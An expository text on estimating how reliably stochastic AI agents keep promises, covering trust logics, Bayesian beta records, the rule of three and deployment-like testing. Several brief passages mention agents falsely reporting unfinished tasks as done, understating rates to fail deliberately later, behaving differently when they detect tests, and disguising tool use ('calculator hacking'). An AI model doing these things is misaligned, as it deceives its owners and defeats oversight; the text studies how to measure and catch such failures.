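If an agent keeps half its promises and fails only by chance, each of the four keeping rates, measured over 50 runs, will usually fall between 36% and 64%. Rates of 97% without a commission and 4% with one would be far outside that range. An agent that keeps about 90% in all four circumstances is probably failing for reasons unrelated to price or commission. Further runs could then test other explanations, such as a longer delay before the renewal date or a differently worded request. If the failures persist when the input stays the same, they come from the agent's sampling or from the system that runs it.

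The last step would be to predict the agent's behaviour with merchants it hasn't yet dealt with. Patterns that people notice only after the fact are often accidental, especially when there are few failures. Suppose an owner compares three broken promises on 20 unrelated details, such as whether the merchant is foreign or the request came before noon, and each detail applies to half of all promises. Even if the failures are random, the chance that all three agree on at least one detail is over 99%. The owner should write down the suspected rule and see whether it predicts the fourth failure.

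## Logical rules for deriving trust in a random process

An owner with a record of kept and broken promises may want to know what follows from it. Logicians approach such questions with rules of inference. A rule of inference states which conclusion a person may draw from which premises, and the usual notation puts the premises above a line and the conclusion below it:

$$\frac{\text{If the website works, the agent will cancel}\qquad\text{The website works}}{\text{The agent will cancel}}$$

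A rule is valid if its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are. Either premise here could be false, but the agent cancels in every possible case where both are true.

The inference "It kept its promise, so it will keep the next one" is invalid, because an agent can keep 97 promises and break the 98th. A longer record doesn't make it valid, since the agent can still break the next promise. Nor does a record of 97 promises kept out of 100 imply that the agent will keep the next one with probability 0.97, because an agent with a keeping rate of 0.9 can reach the same record by luck. Adding the premise that the agent always acts as it has acted before would make the original inference valid, but that premise is what is in doubt for a stochastic agent.

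It is easier to derive a conclusion about an agent's record than to predict what the agent will do. Once someone has defined "close enough", a valid rule can determine by arithmetic alone whether 85 kept promises out of 100 are close enough to a declared rate of 0.9.

### Declared and observed probabilities

*Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system* (D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero, 2022) builds a logic around comparisons of this kind. In natural deduction, most symbols have one rule for introducing them into a proof and another for eliminating them. "Typed" means that every statement about a process includes a label for the kind of output, such as "heads" for a coin or "kept" for a promise.

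Each line of a proof is a judgement. It has assumptions on the left of the symbol ⊢ and a statement that holds under those assumptions on the right. If a developer declares that an agent keeps 90% of its promises, the judgement is

$$\Gamma\vdash x:\text{kept}_{0.9}$$

Here Γ is the declared model of the agent, and x is a random variable that takes the value "kept" with probability 0.9. (The declared figure might come from a commitment that states its own probability.) If the real agent, u, then keeps 85 promises out of 100, the judgement is

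$$\Delta\vdash u_{100}:\text{kept}_{85/100}$$

Δ stands for whatever governs the agent's behaviour. The owner doesn't need to know what that is, because the system can represent a completely unknown Δ by giving every output the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1. Another judgement covers the expected frequency in a sample, which is written with a tilde over the number to distinguish it from the observed frequency.

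A sampling rule turns a list of single runs into a frequency, and an update rule merges two samples:

$$\frac{\Delta\vdash u_n:\alpha_f\qquad\Delta\vdash u_m:\alpha_g}{\Delta\vdash u_{n+m}:\alpha_{(nf+mg)/(n+m)}}$$

One rule merges the frequencies from separate samples. If the agent keeps 45 of its first 50 promises and 40 of the next 50, the merged frequency is 85 out of 100. Other rules add the probabilities of mutually exclusive outputs, multiply the probabilities of outputs from independent processes, and revise a prior probability by Bayesian updating.

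### The trust rules

Trust enters a proof when the declared probability a and the observed frequency f differ by no more than a margin ε(n), which depends on the number of runs:

$$\frac{\Gamma\vdash x:\text{kept}_a\qquad\Delta\vdash u_n:\text{kept}_f\qquad|f-a|\le\epsilon(n)}{\Gamma,\Delta\vdash\text{Trust}(u_n:\text{kept}_f)}$$

If the difference is larger than the margin, the same two judgements lead to distrust, which the system writes as UTrust:

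$$\frac{\Gamma\vdash x:\text{kept}_a\qquad\Delta\vdash u_n:\text{kept}_f\qquad|f-a|>\epsilon(n)}{\Gamma,\Delta\vdash\text{UTrust}(u_n:\text{kept}_f)}$$

Each rule that introduces Trust or UTrust has a matching rule that eliminates it. From Trust, the owner may assume that the agent's true rate lies between a − ε(n) and a + ε(n), and from UTrust, that it lies outside that range.

D'Asaro and colleagues leave the choice of margin to the user and suggest one based on a 95% confidence interval. For a declared rate of 0.9 and 100 promises, the usual approximation gives

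$$\epsilon(100)=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{100}}\approx0.059$$

| Promises kept out of 100 | Difference from 0.9 | What the owner can derive |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0.07 | Distrust |
| 84 | 0.06 | Distrust |
| 85 | 0.05 | Trust |
| 95 | 0.05 | Trust |
| 97 | 0.07 | Distrust |

The paper's worked examples use an exact interval around the observed frequency instead of this approximation. With that interval, 84 passes instead of failing, while 83 still fails.

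### What a derivation of trust is worth

These rules resemble a statistical test and can produce the same kinds of error. An agent that keeps 90% of its promises will fall outside the range of 85 to 95 in about 6% of samples of 100 promises. An agent whose true rate is only 80% will fall inside that range about 13% of the time, and its owner could then derive Trust and wrongly assume that the rate was at least 84%.

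With small samples, trust is very easy to derive. After a single promise, the margin is 0.588. If the agent keeps that promise, its success rate of 1 differs from 0.9 by only 0.1, so the owner can derive Trust from one success. This is close to the bad inference this section began with, but the conclusion is weaker, because "Trust" here means only that the record is so far consistent with the declaration.

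A later sample can reverse the conclusion. In one of the paper's examples, someone wants to know whether an unfamiliar die is safe to bet with. It shows a five in 5 of the first 10 throws, so they derive distrust. In the next 20 throws it shows only three more fives, so they derive trust, because 8 out of 30 is close enough to one in six. Both derivations are valid because each is about a sample of a particular size.

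The owner also can't use the rules to detect selective failure without sorting the promises first. Suppose an agent with a declared rate of 0.9 keeps all 80 of its promises to cancel streaming services but only 5 of 20 to cancel gym memberships. Its overall record is 85 out of 100, which is close enough to the declared rate for the owner to derive trust. If the owner treats the two kinds of cancellation as separate processes, as the system allows, neither record fits that rate. The gym record is much too low, and the streaming record is too high, because it exceeds the declared rate by 0.1 and the margin for 80 promises is about 0.066.

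Two agents that are each trusted can fail the test for trust as a pair. D'Asaro and colleagues present a proof that trust carries over from two independent processes to the pair, but it relies on a false inequality. Suppose two agents each declare a 0.9 chance of keeping a promise, and each keeps ten out of ten. Each differs from its declaration by 0.1, within the margin of 0.186 for ten runs. The declared chance that both succeed is 0.81, and both succeeded every time, so the pair differs by 0.19, which exceeds the same margin. The sum of the two agents' differences is a safe upper limit on the pair's difference. An owner who needs one agent to cancel the old broadband and another to order the new one should therefore allow the pair a wider margin or keep a separate record for it.

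### Agents that do better than they declared

The table's last row is odd because an agent that declared 0.9 and kept 97 promises out of 100 gets the same verdict as one that kept 83. Even if an agent that declares 0.9 never breaks a promise, the owner can derive trust only up to the 34th promise. At the 35th, the margin falls below 0.1, and the owner must derive distrust.

This happens because the system checks whether a process matches an intended distribution, and for many processes an excess is as bad as a shortage. Someone betting on a die wants neither too many fives nor too few. In another of the paper's examples, closed-source software shortlists 30 job applicants, and the test for gender bias would reject the software if fewer than 10 or more than 21 of the shortlisted CVs were from women. A two-sided check also suits the agent that promised to audit one expense claim in five at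 random.

An ordinary promise to cancel a subscription is different. Zhang and colleagues' probabilistic commitments set only a minimum, and an owner whose agent beats it has suffered no harm. For these promises, a one-sided condition seems better:

$$f\ \ge\ a-\epsilon(n)$$

With the same margin, the agent with 97 kept promises now passes and the one with 83 still fails. (A one-sided test at the 95% level would use a narrower margin of about 0.049, and 85 would then just miss.)

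The owner still learns from the two-sided test that the declared number is wrong. An owner who believed it may have spent time arranging backups for ten failures when only three were coming. An agent that understates its rate also leaves itself room to fail on purpose later without breaking its commitment. But the agent more likely understated its rate out of caution, and "untrustworthy" is a poor word for that. The owner could keep both tests under different names, using the one-sided test to decide whether the agent has met its commitment and the two-sided test to decide whether its declaration is accurate.

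### Separate probabilities for competence and willingness

How often an agent fails to cancel doesn't show whether it was unable or unwilling to. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) presents a logic, PRTL*, with separate operators for trust in an agent's competence and trust in its disposition, or willingness. Each operator includes a probability, so a formula can express that the owner trusts the agent's willingness to cancel with probability at least 0.9.

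The logic describes a game in which several agents choose actions and chance helps determine what happens next. Each agent has goals and an intention, which the others usually can't see. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent starts with prior probabilities for its goals and intentions and revises those probabilities as they watch it act.

Let ψ be the desired result and ρ a possible history of the game so far, including changes of goal that nobody saw. Let be(ρ) be the probability that the owner gives to that history. If an agent's goals and intention settle how it acts, the two degrees of trust are

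$$\text{competence}=\sum_{\rho}\text{be}(\rho)\ \max_{i\,\in\,\text{legal}}\Pr(\psi\mid\rho,i)$$

$$\text{willingness}=\sum_{\rho}\text{be}(\rho)\ \min_{i\,\in\,\text{possible}}\Pr(\psi\mid\rho,i)$$

An agent's legal intentions are those it is able to adopt, and its possible intentions are those it has some chance of adopting. Competence therefore assumes that the agent picks the most helpful of its legal intentions, while willingness assumes that it picks the least helpful of its possible ones.

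The paper's main example is an investment game. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice gives Bob her money, he can turn their combined 15 dollars into 40, and then either share it equally or keep it all. Bob may be an investor, who shares if he is confident enough that Alice is a willing partner, or an opportunist, who never shares. Alice considers the two equally likely. Once she has invested, her trust in Bob's competence to share is 1, because nothing prevents either type from sharing. Her trust in his willingness to share is ½, because only an investor would do so.

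Alice's belief that Bob will share is lower still, at ⅜. She mistakenly thinks that an investor in his position would share only three times in four, and half of ¾ is ⅜. This mistake doesn't affect her trust in his willingness, because the definition uses the intentions Bob might really adopt, not the ones Alice expects. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people can't normally observe another agent's intentions, and they describe an alternative that uses the truster's own expectations. It would lower Alice's trust in Bob's willingness to ⅜ as well.

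The distinction is useful when an owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is disloyal and would never try to cancel an expensive gym membership. If the agent succeeds 97% of the time when it tries, trust in its competence is 0.97, and trust in its willingness is 0.9 × 0.97, or about 0.87.

The definition works badly when the agent chooses its intention at random. Suppose a loyal agent intends to cancel on 9,999 runs out of 10,000 and only to file the notice on the other one. Because the definition takes the minimum over all possible intentions, trust in the agent's willingness falls to 0. In effect, the operator applies the weaker version of the strict view, which requires that there be no chance the agent chooses to fail. Huang and colleagues advise anyone building a model to give agents few possible intentions, ideally one. Most agents built on language models don't fit that advice,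 so the alternative definition suits them better because it weights each intention by its probability.

### The cost of checking

D'Asaro and colleagues' rules need only a subtraction and a comparison, but checking a PRTL* formula is much harder. For the full logic, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every model and formula. An agent's beliefs depend on everything it has seen, and histories can grow without limit, so there may be no finite set of situations to check. The problem is undecidable even for formulas about only one agent's beliefs.

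Restricting the formulas makes checking possible.

| What the formulas may express | Cost of checking |
|---|---|
| Anything in the full logic | Undecidable |
| Events a fixed number of steps ahead, with limited nesting of beliefs about beliefs | At most exponential time, and at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE |
| Long-run behaviour, with one agent's beliefs and trust, no nesting and some limits on the model | PSPACE-complete |
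| Whether an agent will eventually become certain of something that, once true, stays true | Polynomial time |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Researchers generally expect the hardest of these problems to need exponential time, whereas polynomial time is usually manageable. A formula of the kind that takes the least computation to check might express that, whenever a subscription has ended, there is at least a 0.99 probability that the owner will eventually be sure of it. This would be useful to check in a system for sending confirmations, but it has little to do with whether the agent will cancel the subscription.

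Even an exponential method may finish quickly on a model with a few dozen states. Building the model is probably the bigger obstacle, because someone has to list the states, the actions, the probability of each change and the agent's possible intentions. No such list exists for an agent that runs on a language model.

### Carrying trust from one program to another

Developers replace their agents often, and an owner who trusted the old version may want to know whether that trust extends to the new one. Genco (2024), in *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust*, gives a rule for this. The logic defines trust through knowledge and evidence. If person a knows that j is a justification for statement A, and A is about program t, then a trusts t with respect to A:

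$$\frac{K_a\,(j:A)}{T_a^{\,t}A}$$

Eliminating the trust symbol gives back the knowledge that some justification exists, but not which one.

Genco's example is a woman who organises far-left political gatherings and also tea parties for readers of Victorian love novels. She needs advertising software that won't confuse the two audiences, and long experience has led her to trust a service called s. When another social network launches a service called u, she tests it until she has enough evidence that it is the same program as s. Writing C for "classifies audiences well", she can then derive

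$$\frac{T_a^{\,s}\,C(s)\qquad T_a^{\,u}\,(s=u)}{T_a^{\,u}\,C(u)}$$

A third service, t, also runs the same software as s, but she doesn't know that, so she can't derive any trust in t. Genco designed the logic this way to describe what people with limited information actually trust. For example, a person may trust software from an official website and distrust a pirated copy with identical code.

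Two random programs are equivalent if they produce each output with the same probability, even if they work differently inside. Suppose program s produces output A with probability ¼ and output B with probability ¾. Program u first enters an intermediate state, which with probability ¾ is one that leads to A a third of the time and to B otherwise, and with probability ¼ is one that always leads to B. So u produces A with probability ¾ × ⅓ = ¼, the same as s, and the two are equivalent.

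The logic has no method for finding these probabilities. Genco suggests getting them from a system like the one by D'Asaro and colleagues, but samples can show only that two rates are close, while the rule requires them to be equal. Even with 1,000 promises from each of two agents, an owner could not reliably tell a keeping rate of 0.90 from one of 0.89. The owner could replace "the same" with "within two percentage points", but the error could then grow with each new version, and after five updates the agent might be ten points worse than the one the owner tested.

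Trust also cannot be misplaced in this logic. Known and justified statements are always true in it, so if the organiser trusts s to classify well, then s does classify well. An owner whose agent fails would therefore have to conclude that they had never trusted it. Genco compares justifications to evidence in a court of law, but such evidence sometimes supports a false verdict.

### Rules that depend on the level of trust

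The rules so far derive a statement about trust, whereas Bergstra and Burgess (2014), in *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals*, start from a level of trust and derive what to do. In their example, a consultant tells a user that certain computer programs are adequate for certain tasks. The user's trust in the consultant has five levels, from −2 (strong distrust) through 0 (neutral) to 2 (strong trust). In the examples, trust rises one level after a kept promise, unless it is already at the top, and falls one level after a broken promise.

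| Trust in the consultant | If the consultant recommends a new program | If the user has already prepared a program that only this consultant recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Prepare to use it | Use it when the task comes up |
| 0 | Don't prepare it | Use it when the task comes up |
| −1 | Don't prepare it | Use it only if it has already done that task |
| −2 | Don't prepare it | Unload it |

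If several programs are ready for the same task, the user picks the one with the most trusted recommender. If there is a tie, the user picks the program whose recommenders have the highest combined trust level, and if that also ties, the one recommended most recently.

The user first asks whether the promise is credible, meaning that someone of the promiser's kind could keep it. Nobody should believe a person who promises to fly like a bird, however honest that person has been. Such a promise may also lower trust in the promiser. This test would catch some empty promises, such as when an agent with no scheduler promises a reminder.

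The order of events can matter more than the overall record. In one example, a user at trust level 1 tries a program that fails. Trust falls to 0, the user ignores the consultant's next recommendation, and nothing later restores the trust. In another example, a different program succeeds before the failure. Trust rises to 2 and then falls back to 1, so the user accepts the later recommendation, which turns out well.

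Suppose a subscription owner applied these rules and stopped accepting promises at level 0. An agent that started at level 2 would lose the owner's trust the first time it broke two promises in a row. If it broke promises at random, this would take about 110 promises on average at a rate of one in ten, and about 1,140 at a rate of three in a hundred. But an agent that kept every other promise could start at level 1, keep its first promise, and then alternate between levels 2 and 1 forever.

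Bergstra and Burgess leave open whether the rules are consistent. The rules seem to conflict in at least one case. Suppose a user has prepared two programs with different recommenders but has never used either, and trust in both recommenders has dropped to −1. The rule for that level forbids using either program, while the tie-breaking rules select one.

### What the principal must already know

Each of these systems needs information that the owner has to get from somewhere else.

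| System | What the owner must already have | What the owner can derive |
|---|---|---|
| D'Asaro and colleagues | A declared rate, a margin and an accurate record of comparable runs | Whether the record fits the declaration |
| Huang and colleagues | A full model of the agent and its surroundings, and prior probabilities for its goals and intentions | Separate probabilities for its competence and willingness |
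| Genco | A justification for trusting one program, and evidence that another is equivalent | Trust in the other program |
| Bergstra and Burgess | A starting level of trust and a verdict on each past promise | Whether to act on the next promise |

An ordinary owner could realistically apply D'Asaro and colleagues' rules with a developer's declared rate and a year of card statements, and Bergstra and Burgess's with even less information. Genco's rule is more useful to a developer, who can run two versions of an agent side by side thousands of times. Huang and colleagues' logic suits engineers who design a system from explicit parts, such as a delivery robot with a known list of actions.

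The systems also differ in how much harm a false premise does. If the owner's prior for disloyalty should have been 20% instead of 10%, trust in the agent's willingness to cancel the gym membership falls only modestly, from about 0.87 to 0.78. A false record can reverse the result. If the agent kept 83 promises out of 100 but reported "done" for ten of the 17 it broke, and the owner believed the reports, the owner would count 93 kept promises. That is well within the margin of a declared rate of 0.9, so the owner could derive trust without making a logical mistake.

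## Estimating an agent's reliability from its record

An owner can use D'Asaro and colleagues' rules to check whether a record fits a rate declared by a developer. Often nobody has declared one, and the owner has only the record of 97 promises kept and three broken. A standard statistical method uses such a record to estimate the keeping rate p and how far off that estimate could be.

### Updating on kept and broken promises

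An owner who knows nothing about a new agent might consider every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. Statisticians call this starting point a uniform prior. Once the agent has a record, the owner works out how probable each value of p would have made it. An agent with keeping rate p has probability p⁹⁷(1 − p)³ of keeping and breaking promises in exactly the order the owner saw. Multiplying the prior by this quantity, and rescaling the result so that it adds up to 1, gives the owner's revised distribution for p:

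$$f(p\mid\text{record})\ \propto\ 1\times p^{97}(1-p)^{3}$$

This is a beta distribution. Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1) and a mean of α/(α + β). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and the owner updates it by adding one to α for each kept promise and one to β for each broken one. The record of 97 kept promises and 3 broken ones gives Beta(98, 4), which has a mean of 98/102, or about 0.961. About 95% of the distribution lies between 0.916 and 0.989. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed rating online traders in this way.

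The Pólya urn, described in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010), gives the same numbers. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random from the urn, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Here a white ball stands for a kept promise and a black ball for a broken one, and the urn starts with one of each. After 97 white draws and three black ones, it holds 98 white balls and four black, so the chance that the next ball is white is 98/102.

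If the agent keeps its next promise, the urn gains a white ball, and the chance for the promise after that rises to 99/103. The chance that it keeps all of the next ten is therefore

$$\frac{98}{102}\times\frac{99}{103}\times\cdots\times\frac{107}{111}\approx0.682$$

An owner who treated the mean as the agent's exact rate would estimate the chance of ten kept promises in a row as (98/102)¹⁰, or about 67.0%. That is too low because it ignores that each kept promise would be evidence that the agent is more reliable. Suppose, more simply, that p is either 0.93 or 0.99, with equal probability. The average is 0.96, and 0.96¹⁰ is 66.5%. But an agent with the lower rate keeps ten in a row 48.4% of the time and one with the higher rate 90.4% of the time, which averages 69.4%. The difference grows with the number of promises. If an agent has kept 97 promises and broken 3, its owner should expect it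 to keep all of the next 100 with probability 6.2%, while treating the mean as certain gives only 1.8%.

The choice of prior hardly changes the estimate from a record of 100 promises. Poirier mentions two alternatives to the uniform prior, Jeffreys's Beta(½, ½) and Haldane's Beta(0, 0), which give means of 0.965 and 0.970. The choice matters more when the record is short. *Don't Pass@k*, a framework for evaluating language models from few trials, allows either a uniform prior or one based on earlier evidence about the model. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026), which keeps beta records of an agent's skills, describes the prior as a way to steady estimates based on little evidence, but one that isn't guaranteed to improve them.

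A uniform prior can make estimates from short records worse. After five promises from an agent whose true rate is 0.97, the typical error is about 0.08 for the raw frequency and about 0.14 for the estimate from a uniform prior, because even a perfect record raises that estimate only to 6/7, or about 0.86. An owner who knows that similar agents keep about nine promises in ten could start from a Beta(9, 1) prior, which reduces the typical error to about 0.05.

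### What a clean record supports

If an agent fails each run with probability q, the chance that it gets through n runs without failing is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time, we solve

$$(1-q)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent has kept all n of its promises so far, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided that n was above 30. A hundred promises kept without a failure support a failure rate below about 3%. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, an owner needs about 30,000 promises kept without a failure, which would take more than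 eight years at ten promises a day.

"95% confidence" here means that an agent with a failure rate above 3/n would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. Concluding that the rate is below 3/n with 95% probability also requires a prior, and a uniform prior gives almost exactly the same limit. Jeffreys's prior gives about 1.9/n, so an owner who uses it could stop after roughly 19,000 runs. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn about such disagreements between supposedly neutral priors. They also warn that a cautious upper limit can cause problems in later calculations. After 100 clean runs, an owner who planned for a 3% failure rate would arrange backups for three failures in the next 100, although the uniform prior predicts about one.

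A single failure makes a low rate much harder to establish. With one failure, an owner needs about 47,000 runs to support a rate below one in 10,000, and with three, about 78,000. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control policies trained by trial and error, gives the general limit for k failures in N runs:

$$q_{\max}=\text{the }(1-\delta)\text{ quantile of Beta}(k+1,\,N-k)$$

Here 1 − δ is the confidence level. For three failures in 100 runs at 95% confidence, the limit is about 7.6%. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) uses the same kind of exact limit for the tools an agent depends on, such as a program that removes personal data, and then calculates how likely the agent is to violate a policy.

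These limits apply to a single run. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 runs has a 63% chance of failing at least once in its next 10,000. For dangerous tasks, such as acquiring resources, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the risk over many attempts can also depend on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. Testers divide such a task into milestones and start the agent several times from each, hoping that it never reaches the next one. With four milestones and ten unsuccessful attempts at each, the record supports an upper limit of 1% on the chance that the agent completes the whole task within 169 attempts, if every failure sends it back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that limit for only ten attempts.

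### Exchangeability

All these estimates from a record assume that its runs are exchangeable with each other and with the runs the owner wants to predict. Runs are exchangeable if, in the owner's judgement, their order and circumstances carry no information. For example, "broken, kept, kept" must be as probable as "kept, kept, broken". The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless series of yes-or-no results exchangeable must reason as if they came from a coin with an unknown bias. The probability of any particular sequence with s successes in N runs is then

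$$P(\text{sequence})=\int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{N-s}\,dF(p)$$

where F is the prior for p. The judgement that order doesn't matter is therefore enough to justify using a single keeping rate and a prior, though it doesn't determine which prior.

Poirier explains that exchangeable results need not be independent, and this lets people learn from them. If the owner considered the promises independent, 97 kept promises would be no reason to expect the agent to keep another.

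Exchangeability also depends on what the owner knows. An owner who has never heard of telephone-only merchants may have no reason to treat one cancellation differently from another. Once the owner learns that the agent always fails with those merchants, a promise to cancel with one of them is no longer exchangeable with the rest. The earlier estimate was reasonable given what the owner knew at the time, but the owner would be mistaken to keep using it.

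Repeated runs of one task are also weaker evidence than the same number of runs on different tasks. *LEAF* (2026), which tests robots controlled by AI agents, took tasks that had previously ended in failure and reran each twice with fresh agents. The two runs had the same result in 90% of pairs for Claude Opus 5.5 and 72% for Sonnet 5.5. If a subscription agent always does the same thing with a given merchant, ten clean runs with each of ten merchants amount to ten observations rather than 100. At 95% confidence, they support a failure rate across merchants below about 26%, rather than the 3% that 100 independent runs would support. When comparing models, *LEAF* allows for this by treating all runs of a task as one cluster.

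An average can hide this kind of dependence. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe an agent whose attempts all succeed or all fail, depending on a hidden factor fixed at the start. If the factor is favourable with probability r, the agent passes two milestones in two attempts with probability r, whereas independent attempts would give r². Their certificate therefore requires the tested success rate to be an upper limit on the chance of success after every possible history, not just on average. They call the step from tests to real use the transport assumption, which the tests don't check.

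### When the agent changes

Burgess points out that people who collect data implicitly assume that what they record stays the same. This assumption is doubtful for AI agents because developers update them often. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 replies, while content classed as violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7. Rates also varied while a single model was in use, perhaps partly because OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions.

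After an update, the owner can keep the old record but give it less weight. Suppose the subscription agent's new version keeps 15 promises and breaks five. Adding these to the old record at full weight gives an estimate of 0.926, which looks too high for an agent that has just broken a quarter of its promises. If the owner counts each old promise as a tenth of a promise, the estimate is 0.803. Discarding the old record and starting again from a uniform prior gives 0.727. The right weight depends on how much the update changed the agent, which the developer is better placed to know than the owner.

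An owner who isn't told about updates can automatically give older results less weight. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) studies a rule that multiplies the weight of all earlier results by a constant r, between 0 and 1, whenever a new result arrives. With r = 0.5, five successes give an estimate of about 0.75, compared with 0.86 if all results count equally. If the agent then fails once, the first estimate drops to just under 0.5, while the equally weighted one drops only to 0.75.

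If the estimate reacts quickly, the owner can never become very sure of the agent's reliability. The total weight of the evidence can't exceed 1/(1 − r) observations, which is ten when r = 0.9. (ElSalamouny and colleagues put it at eight, but their own formula gives ten.) At r = 0.9, even an agent that never fails would get an estimate of at most 11/12, or 0.917. An owner who wants to rule out one failure in 10,000 needs evidence from tens of thousands of runs, so they can't discount old runs this quickly.

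Fading is also a crude way to handle an agent that switches between modes, such as one that works well most of the time but fails at nearly everything while its browser tool is down. ElSalamouny and colleagues compare the fading rule with a hidden Markov model, which gives each mode its own success rate and estimates the chance of switching between them. The hidden Markov model needs more data, but it can learn that a run of failures usually ends.

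### New tasks and higher stakes

When an agent takes on a new kind of task, its owner needs a separate record for it. In an earlier example, an agent kept all 80 of its promises about streaming services and 17 of 20 about gyms. Separate beta records give estimates of 0.988 and 0.818, while the combined record gives 0.961 for both. *Bayesian-Agent* keeps a separate record for each combination of skill and context, and assumes exchangeability only within each record. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise recommends keeping the different measures of reliability separate instead of combining them into one score. It also recommends repeated runs and setting minimum results before testing begins.

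The more finely the owner divides the record, the less evidence there is in each part. If the agent has never tried to cancel an insurance policy, a uniform prior gives it a 50% chance of succeeding, which is probably too pessimistic for an agent that handles most other cancellations well. The owner could instead base the prior on the agent's success rates with other kinds of merchant. That prior should be weak if the rates differ a lot, as they do between streaming services and gyms.

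Testers can also save runs by concentrating on the uncertain tasks. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave each task its own beta distribution. They chose each new run to reduce their uncertainty about how many tasks the system would pass with more than a chosen probability. On two benchmarks for agents, this method took 43–44% fewer runs than spreading them evenly. It helped little on a test of harmful requests, because the model refused nearly all of them, leaving few uncertain cases.

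Higher stakes can break exchangeability even when the task looks the same. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by making honest sales and rating each other favourably. Their small sales were poor evidence of how they would behave with a large sum at stake. An AI agent's failures can also depend on incentives, so an owner shouldn't use a record of $5 magazine transactions to predict what it will do with a $2,000 contract.

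Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback from valuable transactions. This stops a trader from building a reputation on trivial ones, but it can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the owner counts one $2,000 promise as 400 promises worth $5 each and the agent keeps it, the agent's estimated reliability is above 0.99, although the owner has seen only one result. It is safer to keep separate records for different price ranges, test the agent on expensive cases where a failure does no harm, and raise its spending limit in steps.

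### Testing under deployment conditions

Tests of high-stakes cases are useful only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring whether models can recognise tests, notes that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Running more tests solves neither problem, because even thirty thousand clean runs in a recognisable test show only how the agent behaves in recognisable tests.

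Williams and colleagues tried to make tests resemble real use by building them from real conversations. They removed a model's last reply from each conversation, had a new model write a replacement, and counted how often the replacements were bad. When they asked GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was a test or real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of each type of traditional test as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that it gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones.

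The method gives useful but rough estimates. Its predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of the largest errors. Overall, the simulation did about as well as simply assuming that rates were the same as for the previous model. But it made the better prediction for eight of the 11 types of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

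Sampling still can't reliably detect very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages, and a problem that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Problems nobody has thought of must be more common to be detected. With a sample of about 700,000, Williams and colleagues set their threshold for new kinds of misalignment at about 2.9 per 100,000. This is nearly seven times what the rule of three would give, because they assumed their search would reliably find a problem only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds.

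A developer could test a new subscription agent similarly by replaying last month's requests with simulated merchants. The simulation would have to copy the merchants' errors as well as their forms. In a study of coding agents, Williams and colleagues had one language model imitate the tools that another was using. A third model compared these simulated runs with real ones and initially mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the imitating model was given access to the original run, the code, past tool responses and read-only services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about chance.

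### Other people's reports

Owners can gather evidence faster by sharing their records. If two owners have independent records for the same agent and trust each other completely, they can add up the kept and broken promises. If they don't trust each other completely, they can use subjective logic, which Jøsang developed to track uncertainty as well as probability.

In subjective logic, an opinion about whether the agent will keep a promise has three parts that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. For a record of k kept promises and m broken ones,

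$$b=\frac{k}{k+m+2},\qquad d=\frac{m}{k+m+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{k+m+2}$$

The owner gets a single probability by adding a share of the uncertainty to the belief. This share, the base rate, is the probability the owner would give before seeing any evidence. With a base rate of ½, the result equals the mean of the beta distribution.

| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
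| No promises yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 24 kept, none broken | 0.923 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.962 |
| 97 kept, 3 broken | 0.951 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.961 |

The last two agents have almost the same probability, but the owner is almost four times as uncertain about the one with the shorter record. Wang and Singh instead measure certainty from the probability distribution that the evidence supports. The two measures can differ because Jøsang's uncertainty depends only on the number of promises, so it is the same for 50 kept and 50 broken as for 100 kept and none broken, although the beta distribution is about five times as wide in the first case.

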